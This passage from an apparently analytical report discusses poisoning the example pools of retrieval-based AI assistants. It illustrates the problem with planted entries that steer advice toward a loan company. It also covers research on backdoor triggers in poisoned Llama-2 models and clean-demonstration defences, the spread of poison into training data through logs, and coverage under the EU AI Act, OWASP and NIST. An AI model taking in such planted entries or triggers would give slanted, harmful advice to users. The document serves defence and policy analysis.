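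The same ease of change makes the pool harder to test. If 30 entries a day go live as soon as a reviewer approves them, the assistant goes through almost 11,000 slightly different versions a year, and nobody tests most of them. A training operator who releases a new model every three months has only four versions to test, and nobody can alter a version between testing and use without access to the weights. A pool operator could similarly test each version before release by admitting entries in weekly batches and running a fixed set of questions on each batch. Contributors would then wait up to a week for their entries to go live, and the operator would have to run 52 tests a year instead of four.

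Somebody also has to run those tests. A charity with two employees can rent a model from a large company and attach a pool to it. The company's safety team, if it has one, tested the model without the pool and may not know the pool exists. Fine-tuning doesn't solve this by itself, since a charity can do that too, but it produces a finished model that someone could send to an outside tester.

Fewer people handle a trained model after release, though not necessarily before it. Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning Primer*, a memorandum for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, notes that an attacker may only have to place material where future systems are likely to ingest it. Hershkovitz calls remedies applied after training immature and costly, and warns that audits of finished models can miss small, well-placed distortions. The seven-minute retraining run is an exception on cost,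 but the warning about audits still applies to it.

So the claim holds for repair once someone notices the problem, but I expect it to fail for prevention in many real deployments unless the operator adds release tests and puts someone in charge of them.

### Repairing a poisoned model with clean demonstrations

The training operator could also use a pool as a remedy. *Test-time Backdoor Mitigation for Black-Box Large Language Models with Defensive Demonstrations* (Mo, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tests whether clean examples in the prompt can correct a model poisoned in training. The defender rents the model, can't change its weights and doesn't know what the trigger is.

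The researchers poisoned Llama-2-7B with four kinds of trigger, altering 10% of the training data each time. At test time they added five correctly labelled examples per label, which made ten for a film review because it has two possible labels. They chose the examples at random or by similarity to the query. In a third version, they drew at random from examples for which ChatGPT had written a reason for the label. The table shows how often the triggers still produced the attacker's label on film reviews.

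| Trigger | No examples | Random | Similar | Random, with reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 99.1% | 17.3% | 29.7% | 10.3% |
| Fixed sentence | 99.0% | 60.0% | 64.1% | 52.9% |
| Biblical style | 69.1% | 38.5% | 42.0% | 27.6% |
| Unusual sentence structure | 100% | 55.0% | 61.2% | 40.5% |

Clean examples always helped, and the written reasons helped most, but three of the four triggers still worked at least a quarter of the time. Similar examples did worse than random ones in every row, so an operator should not assume the usual retrieval method is best for this purpose.

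Results were better on a task that involved sorting questions into six types. The success rate of every trigger except the rare word dropped to 7% or less with all three kinds of example. However, accuracy on ordinary questions also fell, from about 97% to about 90%. On film reviews, accuracy changed by less than four points.

These figures give a rough estimate of how much each clean example helps. With the rare word, ten random examples moved the odds of the attacker's label from about 113 to 1 down to about 1 to 5, as if each example had divided the odds by 1.9. With the fixed sentence, the factor was about 1.5. If five honest entries weakened the loan-company advice at these rates, the fine-tuned model would recommend the company in 3% to 8% of answers on the topic instead of 41%. That would be a useful stopgap during the 33 hours of reading. But the estimate assumes that clean examples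 weaken slanted advice as much as they weaken a trigger's effect on labels, which may not be true.

The defender doesn't always need examples of the same task. Mo and colleagues built a mixed pool from 28 other tasks, with three question-and-answer pairs from each, and picked examples from it for Llama-3-8B. These examples also made the attacks less successful, and against some triggers they worked better than film-review examples. The defender can sometimes do without a pool. When the researchers had the same model describe the query before answering it, the success rate of the rare-word attack fell from 99.7% to 9.7%.

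This remedy leaves the poison in the weights. The planted behaviour can return whenever a prompt omits the examples, and other users of the same weights get no protection. The extra examples also make every query slower and more expensive. Anyone who can alter the clean pool can weaken the repair, so an operator who relies on it should keep those examples in a closed pool, away from the public web form.

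### How pool entries become training data

Poison can also move from the pool into a model's weights. This happens most directly when an operator fine-tunes on the pool itself, perhaps to avoid sending five examples with every query. Less obviously, it can happen when operators or model companies train on logged conversations, which can contain both the retrieved entries and the answers they shaped.

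Suppose the pool operator copies three months of logs for training and discovers the attack a month later. The copy holds 900,000 answers, and about 7,400 of them recommend the loan company, although the attacker wrote only ten entries. Even a random 1% sample of the copy would contain about 74 slanted answers, more than seven times the number of entries the attacker wrote.

Purging the pool at this point does not change the copy. Searching the copy for the ten original texts, or for their hashes, misses the answers because the model worded them differently. They are recorded as the operator's own assistant's replies to real users, so a filter based on origin would probably keep them. The operator needs the prompt log again, this time to exclude every answer whose prompt contained a purged entry.

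That exclusion would remove about 16,000 answers, more than half of them harmless. They are under 2% of the copy, so the loss hardly matters overall, but they make up 89% of the answers about lending to relatives. The new model would have far fewer examples of the topic on which it most needs honest ones.

Once a log entry or an answer has left the operator's control, the operator may not learn where it went. Companies that sell general-purpose models in the EU must publish a summary of their training content. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on the summary, it must disclose whether they trained on users' interactions with their services. They must update it every six months if they train further on data that changes it, or sooner if the change is significant. But the summary describes kinds of data and the services they came from, so the operator could learn that a company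 trains on conversations, but not whether those conversations included the loan-company answers.

Hershkovitz describes the Pravda Network, a Russian-linked operation that places manipulated content in open sources, including Wikipedia editions. The same text can then enter training data, if developers scrape it, and prompts, if a retrieval system fetches it, without first passing through an example pool. Deleting it from one system does not remove it from the other.

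A poisoned model can also put the slant back into a newly cleaned pool if an operator uses it to draft new entries or merge old ones.

### What EU law covers

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, distinguishes between the two operators through its definitions of data. In spring 2026, the European Commission's *Article 3* page defined training data as data used to train a system by "fitting its learnable parameters", and input data as data that a system receives or acquires and bases an output on. The 1,000 pairs are training data for the second operator. On a plain reading, they are input data for the first, because retrieval doesn't change the parameters.

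This matters most under Article 10, which sets out how providers must manage training, validation and testing data. The European Commission's *Article 10* page, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, lists duties that would suit an example pool well. Providers must consider where data came from, how people labelled and cleaned it, which biases it may contain and what is missing. The data must also be free of errors as far as possible. But the article doesn't mention input data, and where a system involves no model training, it applies these duties only to testing data. The pool operator would therefore have to meet them for the questions used to test the assistant before launch, but not for the entries that shape its answers. A non-binding summary at the top of the page is broader and extends the duties to all datasets in high-risk systems, even without model training.

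Article 15 comes closer to covering the attack. In its spring 2026 wording on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, it requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties" who try to alter a system's outputs by exploiting its vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, providers must also have measures against data poisoning, which the article describes as manipulation of the training data set, and against inputs designed to make a model err. A poisoned pool entry isn't in the training data set, but it could count as an input of this kind, although the pool operator might argue that slanted advice isn't an error. The general resilience requirement probably still covers the attack. The operator might argue that the contributor had permission to use the web form, but that permission hardly extends to manipulating the answers. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence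 Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) had already identified legal shortcomings in this article.

Article 15 also addresses feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. An agent that stores its own runs as examples fits this description. But the rule applies to systems that "continue to learn" after release, and the article doesn't settle whether a growing memory counts as learning when the model's weights stay fixed.

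An organisation that launches an assistant under its own name is a provider under the Act, even if it rents the model. One that buys a finished assistant and fills its example pool is a deployer, covered by Article 26. In the spring 2026 wording on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers who control input data must ensure it is relevant and sufficiently representative. The loan-company entry is relevant to questions about family loans, and the article doesn't require deployers to check where an entry came from or whether it is correct. The article's requirement to keep a system's automatic logs for at least six months may be more useful, if those logs record which entries went into each prompt.

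All three articles concern only high-risk systems, and they don't apply yet. The amendment that postponed them took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives a start date of 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act, which include employment, education and credit assessment, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. An assistant that advises people about their relatives probably isn't high-risk, but a version that helped a lender decide who gets a loan could be.

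| Rule | Pool entries | Fine-tuning pairs | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 10: origin and quality of data | outside it | covered in high-risk systems | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Article 15: resistance to attack | probably covered, but not named | covered by name in high-risk systems | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Article 26: deployer's input data | must be relevant and representative in high-risk systems | outside it | December 2027 or August 2028 |
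| Article 53: public summary of training content | normally outside it | rarely covered, because the duty falls on model providers | August 2025 |

The last row concerns the training summary mentioned earlier. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) leaves out data that a model uses in operation, such as retrieved text, unless the model "actively learns" from it. In-context learning probably does not meet that condition, because the exemption for retrieved text would mean little if reading a prompt counted as active learning. The Commission acknowledges in a footnote that such data may strongly influence outputs, and it invites companies to disclose it voluntarily.

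The training operator is exempt from this duty for a different reason. Someone who modifies a model becomes its provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on general-purpose models. Under the same guidance, a model generally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations. A third of that is nearly 800,000 times the computation in the seven-minute run. So if neither service is high-risk, none of the four rules in the table applies to either operator.

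### Security lists and official guidance

Voluntary guidance covers more than the Act does, but sources differ on what to call the attack. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of software security risks, defines data poisoning broadly in *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning*, as manipulation of pretraining, fine-tuning or embedding data. Embedding data seems to include text that a system stores as vectors for retrieval, as the advice assistant does.

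OWASP replaced that list in August 2026. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that the new list still has an entry for data and model poisoning, with separate entries for prompt injection and for weaknesses in vectors and embeddings. A poisoned demonstration could plausibly belong under any of the three. If an organisation assigns data poisoning to the people who train models and prompt injection to the people who build applications, each team may assume that the other is looking after the pool.

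The closest fit is the entry on memory and context poisoning in OWASP's list for agents. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), written by one of the list's leaders, describes the central problem as an agent that carries untrusted input forward instead of just processing it. A summary by the security company Palo Alto Networks, *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide*, includes retrieval stores, memories and context windows, and mentions biased reasoning as well as false knowledge. Biased reasoning would cover slanted advice. However, the advice assistant isn't an agent, so its operator might never open the list.

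The US standards institute NIST publishes a taxonomy of attacks on AI systems. Its 2025 edition separates poisoning during training from indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker controls outside material that a deployed model takes in. Poisoning an example pool is closer to indirect prompt injection, even if the poisoned entry contains no instruction.

In May 2025, the US agencies NSA and CISA and foreign partners issued guidance on AI data security that covers data used to operate AI systems as well as data used to train them. It recommends tracking where data came from, checking its integrity with hashes and signing trusted revisions. Both operators could follow this guidance, though signatures would not have kept out the loan-company pairs.
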